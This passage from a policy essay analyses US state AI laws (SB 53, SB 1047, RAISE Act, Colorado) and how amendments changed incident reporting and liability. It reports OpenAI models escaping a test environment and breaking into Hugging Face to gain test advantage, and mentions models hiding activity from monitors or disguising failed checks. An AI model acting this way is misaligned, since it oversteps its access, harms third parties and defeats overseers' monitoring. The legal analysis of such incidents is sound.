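The July bill would not have covered this as a loss of control, because there was no injury or property damage. It would have covered the event if the model had deceived its developer, for example by hiding its activity from a monitor, or had reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. A model that found an existing security gap might have done neither. The original RAISE Act was better suited to near misses because it listed a critical failure of controls, though someone would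 still have had to judge whether the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm.

**The break-in at Hugging Face.** In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took information that helped them on the test, but the immediate harm was limited.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly but that the incident triggered no duty under California's law. Booth describes the law's bar as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but that is the bar for catastrophic risk. For loss of control, a single injury would have been enough, but none was reported.

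The July text would probably have covered the break-in. It included any loss of control that caused damage to or loss of property, with no minimum amount, and it defined property to include intangible property, which plausibly covers confidential information and working computer systems. But the bill never defined "loss of control", and a lawyer could object that copying information doesn't deprive the owner of it. The deception rule might also have applied, depending on whether the models had misled OpenAI or only got past its barriers.

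According to Booth, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure. The definition mostly supports him. The models acted on their own and got through OpenAI's controls. An autonomous attack on a real company is also fairly strong evidence that a similar model could do much more damage.

But the original act covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It might not have covered a model being tested elsewhere, so Bores's claim depends on where OpenAI did the work. The rewrite, as introduced, also moved the effective date from March 2026 to January 2027. Neither version was in force in July, so New York imposed no duty to report the incident under either definition.

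The EU AI Act did require the incident to be reported, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. They warned that future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI also told the European AI Office about this one.

A duty to report would not have prevented this break-in, and OpenAI made its announcement within days of Hugging Face reporting the attack. Earlier reports might have been more useful. Constantin writes of a "months-long breakout" by OpenAI's agents before the hack. The state could have investigated that breakout if a law had required OpenAI to report it. Whether the July text would have required a report depends on what those agents did.

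### Whether a narrower change would have worked

SB 53's drafters clearly meant the reporting system to cover some events before anyone was hurt. The committee wrote in its July analysis that the system should catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", and it repeated this in September, after the injury requirement had been added. The enacted law's findings also say that the government needs prompt reports of "ongoing and emerging risks". Removing stolen weights therefore removed a case the drafters had intended to cover.

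There is a reasonable case for some narrowing. "Unauthorized access" to weights could include an employee opening the wrong folder or a contractor using an account that should have expired. The state must review every report a developer submits, so a large number of trivial ones could make it harder to notice a report of a serious theft. The paperwork could also distract the people handling an incident, as Anthropic argued about SB 1047's 72-hour deadline.

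The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies raised four objections to the July bill that bear on reporting. They complained of vague triggers, and they said developers couldn't report incidents involving models that other companies had modified and now controlled. They also wanted more time to investigate and broader protection for confidential information. None of the objections that the committee printed asks for an injury requirement, and that requirement does little for most of them:

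- **Vague triggers.** "Loss of control" was vague in July and is still undefined. The theft of weights was one of the clearest triggers in the bill.
- **Other companies' models.** The legislature could have limited reporting to models under the developer's control, a phrase the July bill already used in its rules on safety plans. It did not, and the trade groups were still complaining about other companies' models in September.
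- **Time to investigate.** The right to amend a report helps with this, because a developer can report what it knows and correct it later. That addition was a fix, and it removed no cases.
- **Confidentiality.** The July amendments had already exempted incident reports from California's public records law. A report also needs little detail, only a date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. A thief could still steal reports from the state, but a one-paragraph notice that someone has copied a model would be of little use to them.

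The main remaining defect is over-reporting. The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June, addressed this by requiring that an event show an increased risk of critical harm. In September, SB 53's drafters used almost the same idea for deceptive models. They could have applied that wording to theft as well, which would have excluded the wrong-folder case while still covering the thief.

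The best argument against this cure is that it is also vague. A developer would have to judge within days whether a theft had made a catastrophe more likely, and would have a reason to decide it hadn't. An injury is much easier to identify, but a rule can be clear without waiting for one. The legislature could have required a report whenever someone copied most or all of a frontier model's weights to a place outside the developer's control. Few companies have such models, and these thefts should be rare. If they turn out to be common, the state has even more reason to know about them.

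The amendment on stolen weights therefore weakened the bill. The amendment on property damage did too, although the old wording needed work. Under the July text, a model that damaged one customer's files could have triggered a report, and a minimum dollar amount would have fixed this. Under the new text, if a loss of control destroys $900 million of property but injures no one, the damage no longer makes it an incident, and it falls just below the threshold for a catastrophe.

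The change to the deception rule looks like a fix. A coding model might disguise a failed check to get past a monitor, and reporting every such episode to an emergency office would help nobody. The new wording still requires reports of the dangerous cases. Removing the requirement to report when a model reaches a new danger threshold is harder to judge, because large developers must still publish summaries of their risk assessments or send those summaries to the state.

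New York needed the injury requirement less than California did, because its bill already limited reports to events that showed an increased risk. In her signing memo, Hochul asked for "certain clarifications" about what companies must report. Some would have been reasonable, since "unauthorized use of a frontier model" is a broad phrase, but exempting every theft that has not yet hurt anyone goes well beyond clarifying it. Gounardes, who saw the change as a concession, told the Public Press that the governor's office insisted on California's approach and that he hoped to reverse it later.

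### OpenAI's request in 2026

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin quotes OpenAI as defining a serious incident as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

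Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year before making this request. The request is some evidence that a large developer can accept legal duties that apply before anyone is hurt, but it is weaker evidence about smaller developers. One expert in the same article suggested that the request might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors, since the safeguards are expensive.

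The request does not show that the 2025 amendments were a mistake, or that OpenAI thinks they were. OpenAI did not ask to restore the July definition. Its proposed wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not cover a human thief who copies a model's weights and might not cover a model that escapes into its own developer's network. The argument that the change on stolen weights was a loss depends on the texts available in September 2025, including New York's alternative, not on the break-in.

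The request also concerns a different gap from the one that left the break-in unreported. SB 53's reporting duty isn't limited to released models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The break-in fell outside the rule on losing control because nobody was injured. Extending the law to earlier stages of development would not change that unless the legislature also added incidents like OpenAI's to the definition or relaxed the injury requirement.

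## Checking a claim that a provision was unconstitutional

The trade groups' objections to SB 53's reporting rules were mostly practical. Defenders of an amendment sometimes make a stronger claim, that a court would have struck down the old clause anyway. If they are right, the amendment may have given up protection that would never have existed in practice. Few readers can judge a constitutional argument at sight, though, so it is easy to accept one without asking what exactly was wrong with the clause. Four steps are enough to check most of these claims:

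1. Name the part of the Constitution and the legal doctrine.
2. Find the closest decided case, and note who won and at what stage.
3. Ask whether the amendment removes the defect that the court found or something else.
4. Look for a narrower cure.

"This raises First Amendment concerns" is too vague to check, because courts apply very different tests to different rules about speech. The stage of the case also matters, because many of the rulings people cite concern preliminary injunctions, in which a judge predicts who will probably win and blocks the law while the case continues.

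### The usual objections and their tests

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts first ask whether a law regulates expression, and then whether it depends on the content of what people say. If it does, the state must usually prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws pass. Courts are more lenient when a state makes a company disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its own product. Much of the argument over compelled speech in AI bills is about which test applies.

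In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit left in place a block on the part of California's online child-safety law that made businesses write reports on the risk of children seeing harmful material, and then reduce that risk. The judges thought this made companies give opinions about content. Less than three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court rejected the state's argument that this was transparency about a product, and held that the law forced companies to take positions on disputed political questions. The judges also suggested a narrower rule, under which a company would say whether it moderates a category of speech without having to define it. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce the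 disputed parts.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose less political matters, such as how they test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But a risk assessment is partly opinion, so a company could still argue that X Corp. applies. A rule that requires test results and incident dates is legally safer than one that requires the company's opinion of how dangerous its models are.

Companies often challenge a whole law before it takes effect, which lawyers call a facial challenge. The Supreme Court made this harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) by requiring challengers to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against all its other applications. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, failed to meet this requirement in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that a child-safety law singled out businesses by their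 content. The judges said the law might also cover ride-hailing and ticketing apps because of their users' ages, and NetChoice had not shown how the law would work for them. They lifted the block on the law as a whole. Someone checking an amendment can therefore ask how many of a clause's applications are unconstitutional. If only a few are, the legislature may be able to exempt those and keep the rest.

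A law is too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Courts are stricter about this when speech is involved. In the same 2026 decision, the judges kept blocking a ban on using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. California gave clear examples, such as using the data to connect a child with an abuser, but the judges asked whether lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings would also count. They also objected to the phrase "best interests of children". Family courts use it all the time, but they apply it to one child they have studied, while a website would have had to work out what was best for every child who might visit.

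A familiar legal phrase won't always save a clause from a vagueness challenge, and neither will a requirement that the company knew of the harm, if the harm itself is unclear. The fix can be small, because a legislature can often list the harms it has in mind. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars, so that definition is harder to attack as vague than the law's undefined "loss of control".

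Companies also argue that a state can't regulate AI developed elsewhere. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Under Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), a challenger can still argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, but this is hard to prove. If a bill applies only to AI that companies offer or use in the state, the fact that a developer is in another state is a weak reason to narrow it.

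Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by saying so expressly, by regulating a subject so fully that it leaves no room for the states, or by passing a law that conflicts with the state's. Anyone who raises this objection should be able to name the federal statute or regulation that preempts the state law. NetChoice named two statutes in its challenge to the child-safety law, and the trial judge found it unlikely to win on either one, partly because the parties had argued the points briefly. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued in December 2025, set up a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state AI laws, according to the law firm Proskauer. The order could lead to a lawsuit or a federal regulation, but it isn't a statute and doesn't cancel a state law by itself.

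### SB 53's good-faith exemption

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. It also forbids the largest developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The enacted text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. A defender of the exemption might say that the First Amendment required it.

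The relevant doctrine is the First Amendment's protection of some falsehoods, not compelled speech, because the clause punishes false statements and doesn't require anyone to speak. The old clause may have been unconstitutional because it punished honest mistakes. Other parts of SB 53 make this problem worse by requiring the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Without the exemption, a developer might have had to publish an estimate and then pay a penalty because it turned out to be wrong.

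No ruling fits the old clause exactly. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, which shows that a state can't punish a statement merely for being false. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Court held that states could not hold publishers liable for defamation without some fault, but that carelessness could be enough when the victim was a private person. But states have much more freedom to ban misleading commercial speech, such as advertising. California could argue that a developer's safety claims are commercial, though that is less certain after X Corp. The old clause therefore carried a real legal risk, but a court might well have upheld it.

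Three test cases help show what the exemption removed:

- A developer tests carefully and reports that its model gives little help with making a pathogen. Outside researchers later find a way to get that help.
- An executive announces that a model passed its safety tests without reading the results, which show that it failed.
- A company knows that its model failed and says that it passed.

Only the careful developer is exempt. The executive may have been sincere but was not reasonable, and the company did not act in good faith. The exemption requires a statement to be both reasonable and made in good faith, so it protects honest, careful mistakes but not careless ones, which is close to the line the Supreme Court drew in Gertz.

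A narrower exemption could have covered only predictions and opinions, leaving developers fully responsible for factual claims, such as whether a test took place. This would have made little difference in practice, because a company rarely has a reasonable excuse for misreporting its own tests. An exemption for anything the speaker sincerely believed would have been worse, because it would have given executives a reason not to read the test results.

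The exemption has some drawbacks. The attorney general may have to argue about what a company knew, and a developer whose statement was reasonable at the time doesn't break this rule by leaving it uncorrected, though the exemption wouldn't cover repeating it after learning it was wrong. Overall, the exemption looks like a fix. It would be a good change even if a court would have upheld the old clause, because penalizing developers for mistakes they made despite being careful gives them a reason to say as little as possible. SB 1047's removal of perjury penalties addressed a related worry.

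### Colorado's lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It also required businesses that used "high-risk" AI systems ("deployers") to run risk-management programs, assess each system's impact and review it every year, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Deployers had to tell people when AI was involved in a decision, and let them correct their data and appeal.

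Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations. Those quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* were policy objections about innovation and competition, not constitutional ones. Simon's *Colorado's AI Act* describes a special session in August 2025 for which companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists. A deal to change the act failed over how much liability developers and deployers should face, so the legislature only postponed the act from February to June 2026. A working group that Polis had convened published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026.

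On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the act. It made four claims:

- **Speech.** xAI said the act would force it to redesign or retrain its Grok model, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It also objected to mandatory disclosures about how it reduced bias.
- **Vagueness.** Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that xAI called several terms inadequately defined, including "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination".
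- **Interstate commerce.** xAI pointed out that it has no offices in Colorado, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes. It also argued that the burdens clearly outweighed the local benefits.
- **Equal protection.** The Fourteenth Amendment limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex, and xAI said the act violated it.

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later and concentrated on equal protection. It objected that the act required companies to prevent disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, even when nobody intended it. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revisions to Landmark AI Regulations* (2026), the government's theory was that companies would have to consider race or sex to comply. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity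 or redress historic discrimination. The motion was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

No judge had ruled on these claims when the legislature replaced the act. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that they cited the possibility that legislators would change the law. The order protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a decision on a preliminary injunction. xAI did not have to request that injunction until 28 days after Colorado finished writing rules under the act or its replacement. A court did stop Colorado from enforcing the act,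 but the pause is not evidence that the act was unconstitutional.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it eight days later. Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### What the replacement cured

The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires deployers to tell people when automated technology will influence an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, a deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days and offer a chance to correct the data and ask for human review. The table matches the law's main features with the claims in the lawsuit.

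| Feature of SB 26-189 | Legal claim it helps with |
|---|---|
| No duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Equal protection, speech and vagueness |
| No exemption for discrimination that promotes diversity | Equal protection |
| General chatbots excluded if nobody intends or markets them for important decisions and their use policies forbid it | Speech |
| "High-risk" systems replaced by technology that "materially influences" a decision, which the attorney general can clarify | Vagueness |
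| No risk-management programs or impact assessments | Speech, in part |
| Legal services dropped from the covered decisions | None |
| Most duties waived for many health-care businesses, except in employment decisions | None |
| Usually 60 days to correct a violation before the state sues, until 2030 | None directly |
| Human review only as far as "commercially reasonable" | None, and the phrase is itself vague |

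The replacement does little about xAI's complaint that Colorado was regulating companies in other states. It still covers any developer doing business in Colorado, wherever it is based. But its duties are lighter, so xAI would find it harder to argue that the burden is excessive. The new law still has several exemptions for federally regulated companies, including one for medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, although Consumer Finance Monitor reported that these exemptions had been eliminated.

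The diversity exemption was probably the act's weakest part constitutionally, especially after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Removing it fixed a plausible defect, and the legislature could have removed it without changing the duty of care. Defining the terms more precisely was also a legitimate fix, for similar reasons.

The decision to remove the whole duty is harder to judge. In a 2015 case about housing in Texas, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the federal Fair Housing Act but warned that race-based remedies could raise constitutional problems. That ruling suggests that a state can make companies look for unintentional discrimination if it doesn't push them toward quotas. Colorado could have limited the duty to discrimination that its existing laws already forbid, and let companies comply by correcting neutral causes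 such as bad data. It could also have met much of xAI's objection about Grok by excluding general chatbots, as the replacement does, while keeping the duty for software sold to screen job applicants or borrowers. But even this narrower duty might fail if courts accepted the Justice Department's broader theory, so the label for removing the whole duty is "unclear".

The legal case for removing all the testing was weaker. Companies can use the 2024 NetChoice ruling to argue against reports that call for opinions, but Colorado could have required deployers to measure how often a system made mistakes and keep the results. That rule would not have made anyone equalize outcomes or publish a view about fairness. Removing the impact assessments without keeping at least a requirement like this was a loss.

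The people involved mostly defended or criticized the replacement on other grounds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It also said the changes might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Both statements can be true, because deleting a duty ends a lawsuit about it whether or not the lawsuit had merit.

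Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told a committee that the new one was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". In Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), he blames spending by technology companies and says the bill responded to the Trump administration's different direction on AI. He was describing a concession, and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who served on the working group, told the committee that all sides had made them.

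Business groups liked the result better. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers it "strikes a reasonable balance", PYMNTS reports, while the venture investor Adam Burrows called it "a massive improvement" but worried about future startups once the period for correcting violations expires. Their quoted reasons concern whether companies can work with the law. NetChoice, however, argued that the 2024 act was unconstitutional because it forced developers to conform to the state's views on fairness.

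### Lawsuits as a lobbying tool

A company can threaten to sue to get changes that it could never win in court. Legislators can't easily tell a good claim from a bad one in the last week of a session, and defending a law takes years even if the state wins. The children's privacy case shows how useful a weak claim can be. NetChoice twice persuaded a trial judge to block the entire law, and the Ninth Circuit overturned most of each order. EPIC filed a brief in the case, and its *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) complains of "overbroad litigation tactics."

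Colorado is a less clear example. xAI's lawsuit can't explain most of the replacement. xAI sued three weeks after the working group's March draft appeared, and Colorado Newsline found SB 26-189 almost identical to that draft, apart from stricter limits on the period for correcting violations. The federal threat had begun earlier, with the December order, and Rodriguez's comments suggest it mattered. But companies had been lobbying against the act well before then, and the 2025 talks broke down over liability.

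The usual reply, that a law protects nobody after a court strikes it down, is fair. California's limits on the use of children's data were still blocked in March 2026 because of vague phrases that the legislature could have replaced with a list of harms. A sponsor would have been wrong to dismiss a warning about those phrases just because it came from a lobbyist.

States also win these cases. In September 2026 a federal judge refused for a second time to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the ruling that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". The judge also faulted xAI for waiting almost three months to sue after the law was signed. Several California lawmakers acknowledged in July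 2025 that their AI and online safety bills could face tough challenges in federal court, but committees advanced the bills anyway, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

Legislators can test a company's threat to sue by offering to narrow the provision. If the company's real concern is what a chatbot says, it should object less to a duty that covers only hiring and lending software. If it still refuses, it should be able to name the ruling that the new wording would violate. It may have a good answer, but if it has none, it probably objects to the duty itself. A well-funded company can sue over almost anything, so when legislators estimate a clause's expected protection, they should count the chance of losing in court and the likely delay, rather than the chance of being sued.

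## Checking a claim that liability was too broad or a duty unworkable

Opponents of an AI bill object to its practical effects more often than to its constitutionality. They argue that it would punish companies for harm they can't prevent, or require work that nobody knows how to do. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), for example, told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. Nobody can test a complaint that general until someone points to a clause and says which company would have been liable, and for what.

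Complaints about liability are usually about how much control the developer had over the harm. Penalizing a developer for harm it could neither foresee nor prevent won't make it more careful, but may discourage it from releasing anything. Anthropic has argued that AI differs from a product like a laptop because the laptop's manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from planning an attack on it, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. On this view, a developer should share liability for some, but not all, misuse by other people.

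The best evidence on whether a duty is unworkable is whether any company already does something similar. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic reported that it had applied its own safety policy to two product launches and found it a reasonable burden for a firm that could afford a $100 million model. But its leaders had spent months drafting that policy, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) was more confident, calling SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. That is a good argument, but a company can change its own policy as soon as it proves awkward, which it can't do with a law.

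Even if the defect is real, the amendment has to address that defect. A fine that is too broad justifies narrowing the fine, not cutting the number of reports. Legislators may repair a duty by changing its deadline or standard, or they may drop it. The difference matters, but a summary may describe both as "streamlining".

### The old and new text of SB 1047

The table compares the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as it stood on 3 July, with the text the Legislature passed at the end of August. "Critical harm" means mass casualties from certain weapons, mass casualties or $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model, or comparably grave harm.

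| Subject | 3 July | End of August |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | The safety plan must give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The plan must meet a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid that risk |
| Fines on developers | For any violation | Mostly only if the violation causes injury, property damage or theft, or is an imminent threat to public safety |
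| Injunctions | Only after similar harm, or if there is an imminent threat | No such condition |
| Compliance reports | Certified under penalty of perjury | A signed statement |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| Tests | The plan names specific tests and sufficient results before training | The plan describes a testing procedure before training, and the developer records tests and results before use or release |
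| Fine-tuning | Creates a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations | Must also cost more than $10 million |
| Link to the harm | The model "caused or enabled" it | The model "caused or materially enabled" it, through something the developer did |

### Reasonable care

"Reasonable assurance" was a vague standard. The July text explained only that it did not mean full or practical certainty, so developers did not know how much certainty they needed. They also had to finish the plan before training, when there was no model to test. Calvin defended the change to reasonable care by arguing that models behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. Courts applying it ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, which includes weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk.

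The change gave up some protection. If the industry's tests for dangerous biological knowledge are poor, a developer that tests as well as anyone else might have a plan that shows reasonable care without giving reasonable assurance. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, called the new standard "more relaxed" in *Guide to SB 1047* and counted it among the biggest practical changes. The final text also lets a court compare a developer's plan with those of its competitors, which could excuse a careless company if its competitors are just as careless. But that comparison is only one of four factors, none of them conclusive, and the July text already included a similar comparison in its proposed jury instructions.

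The legislature could have kept the old phrase and defined it properly, but it would have had to invent a definition, whereas courts have long experience with reasonable care. Both texts also banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a company whose poor tests left serious doubts might still have broken the law by releasing it. The change was probably a fix, though confidence in that judgment is moderate.

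Between July and the end of August, the ban changed in two ways that Calvin's overview does not list. In July it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm, and by the end of August "can" had become "will". That gives developers more credit for safeguards, since a dangerous ability matters less if nobody can use it, but it also requires the state to prove more. The final version also extended the ban, which in July covered only commercial or public use, to a company's internal use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

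### Fines only after harm

From 2026, the July text would have allowed the attorney general to seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the fines could reach $10 million and then $30 million. The fines did not require harm, but an injunction required harm or an imminent threat. The August amendments roughly swapped these conditions, so that fines on developers required harm or an imminent threat and injunctions did not.

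Some early accounts missed the swap. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, published the day after the committee hearing, reported that the state could now seek an injunction only after an event. The final text has no such limit, so Anthropic was still worried about injunctions in August.

Suppose a company releases a $200 million model without writing a safety plan, and nobody is hurt or in imminent danger. The company risked a fine of up to $20 million under the July text, but no fine under the final text. The attorney general could ask a court to order the company to write a plan, but according to Calvin, California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. A company could therefore lose little by ignoring the duty until the state took it to court.

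Calvin wrote that the change responded to concerns about "premature enforcement". Anthropic had argued that the state might fine a company for choosing the wrong precautions in a field where nobody yet knew the right ones. This is a fair objection to fines for poor judgment, but it doesn't apply to a company that has no plan or lies about the one it has. Anthropic accepted this and proposed that the state still be able to act before any harm if a company failed to write, publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

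The amendment therefore cut fines further than Anthropic had asked. Smaller fines that did not require harm were also possible, since the final text let the state fine a cloud provider up to $50,000 for a first failure to carry out the required checks on its customers.

thezvi called the new condition "a huge change" and found it scary to wait for large harms before issuing serious fines. The bar was lower than that, since any injury or property damage would have been enough. But the violation had to cause the harm, and a failure to publish a document rarely injures anyone directly.

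We can say with high confidence that this amendment weakened the bill overall. Easier injunctions made up for part of the loss, but an order to obey the law in future deters less than a fine. SB 53 later allowed fines of up to $1 million on large developers for violations such as failing to publish a required document, without proof of harm. Anthropic supported that bill, which weakens the claim that such fines were unworkable, though it doesn't show what could have passed in 2024.

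### Perjury

The July version of the bill required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Some opponents warned that the bill would send developers to jail. An honest officer had little to fear, because perjury requires knowingly stating something false. But the certificate had to include estimates of the harm a model might cause and of the chance that the safety plan would fail. A cautious lawyer might have advised the officer to keep these sworn estimates as short and vague as possible.

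The amendment removed the oath for estimates and also for facts, such as which tests the company ran. A narrower change would have removed it only for estimates.

How much protection this amendment gave up depends on whether the state could still punish an officer who knowingly lies. Calvin wrote that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply. If so, the amendment mostly removed a frightening word. If not, the company would face no fine for the lie under SB 1047 unless the lie caused harm or created an imminent threat. The loss looks small, but confidence in that judgment is low.

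### The Frontier Model Division

Calvin attributed the division's abolition to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". California Insider reported that committee staff had estimated the bill would cost the state up to $10 million a year, though the July text let the division charge developers fees to cover its costs. Anthropic raised a more serious objection, arguing that the division had a broad and vague mandate in a field without established practices, and no experience of building frontier models.

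The amendments kept the division's duties to update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors, but moved them to the Government Operations Agency. They also kept the board that would have overseen the division, enlarged it from five members to nine, and barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

But the division had other duties, and the final text did not reassign several of them. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications and published summaries of them, advised the attorney general on possible violations, and published anonymized reports of safety incidents. In the final text, developers send incident reports to the attorney general, who has no duty to publish them, so the public might never hear about an incident such as the theft of a model.

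Overhead is a weak reason for dropping the duty to publish incident reports, because an existing office could have removed the names from a few reports and put them online. The public would have learned what companies intended to do from published safety plans, but not what had gone wrong. I am moderately confident that dropping the duty was a loss.

### Tests before release

The July text required developers to name specific tests, and the results that would be good enough, before they began training. Anthropic pointed out that training can take months and that a company can't realistically describe every later test in full before it starts. Calvin gave a similar reason, that testing is often iterative.

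A developer that chooses its tests after seeing the model could choose the ones it will pass. The final text partly addresses this risk. Before training, the developer still had to describe a testing procedure in its plan. It also had to record, where reasonably possible, the actual tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Anthropic had asked the legislature to relax the requirement for repeatable detail, but it stayed.

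Moving the detailed record to a later stage was very likely a legitimate fix, because it gave developers a duty they could carry out while preserving the evidence. But the amendment also removed a useful requirement that developers say in advance which results would be good enough. The legislature could have kept that requirement while letting developers revise the threshold and explain why.

### Harm from modified models

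The complaint about control is strongest for developers that give away their models' weights, because they can't supervise everyone who changes them. Calvin gives the example of a malicious person who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. Someone might argue that the original model had "enabled" the harm. Under the final text, the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model must have caused or materially enabled the harm.

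This wording still covers a model that supplies a missing step in making a pathogen. Because it includes "storage", a developer with poor security could still be responsible if a thief used its stolen model. thezvi thought courts would probably have read the old text in much the same way. If so, the amendment made the rule clearer and removed few or no cases that the drafters had intended to cover. It can be classified as a fix with high confidence.

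The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning is harder to judge. It reassured small open-source developers, but someone who strips out a model's safeguards fully controls that act, however little they spend. Consumer Watchdog and thezvi said the original developer would remain responsible. The developer would then answer for a change it had less control over, although the "materially enabled" rule limits the unfairness.

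The final wording may not have achieved even this. The original developer's duties extend to "covered model derivatives", which the California Legislature defined to include copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy that cost $9 million to fine-tune is neither a new covered model nor a derivative, so it is unclear whether anyone has duties for it.

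The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, since the same definition includes unmodified copies and copies changed in other ways. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, so a court might have read the clause as the drafters intended. But the wording supports the earlier label of "unclear". None of the summaries mentions the problem, so a reader would have to check the definition to find it.

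### What became stricter

The rules on audits became stricter. Binding regulations replaced voluntary guidance, and the state could fine an auditor who knowingly misrepresented the results, even if nobody had been hurt. Audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, another change missing from Calvin's list. But the agency did not have to issue the regulations until 2027, so the earliest audits might have taken place without them.

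Developers now had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, and could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The public gained a lot from this, though the state lost a little access because it would now automatically receive only the redacted plan and the attorney general would have to ask for the rest.

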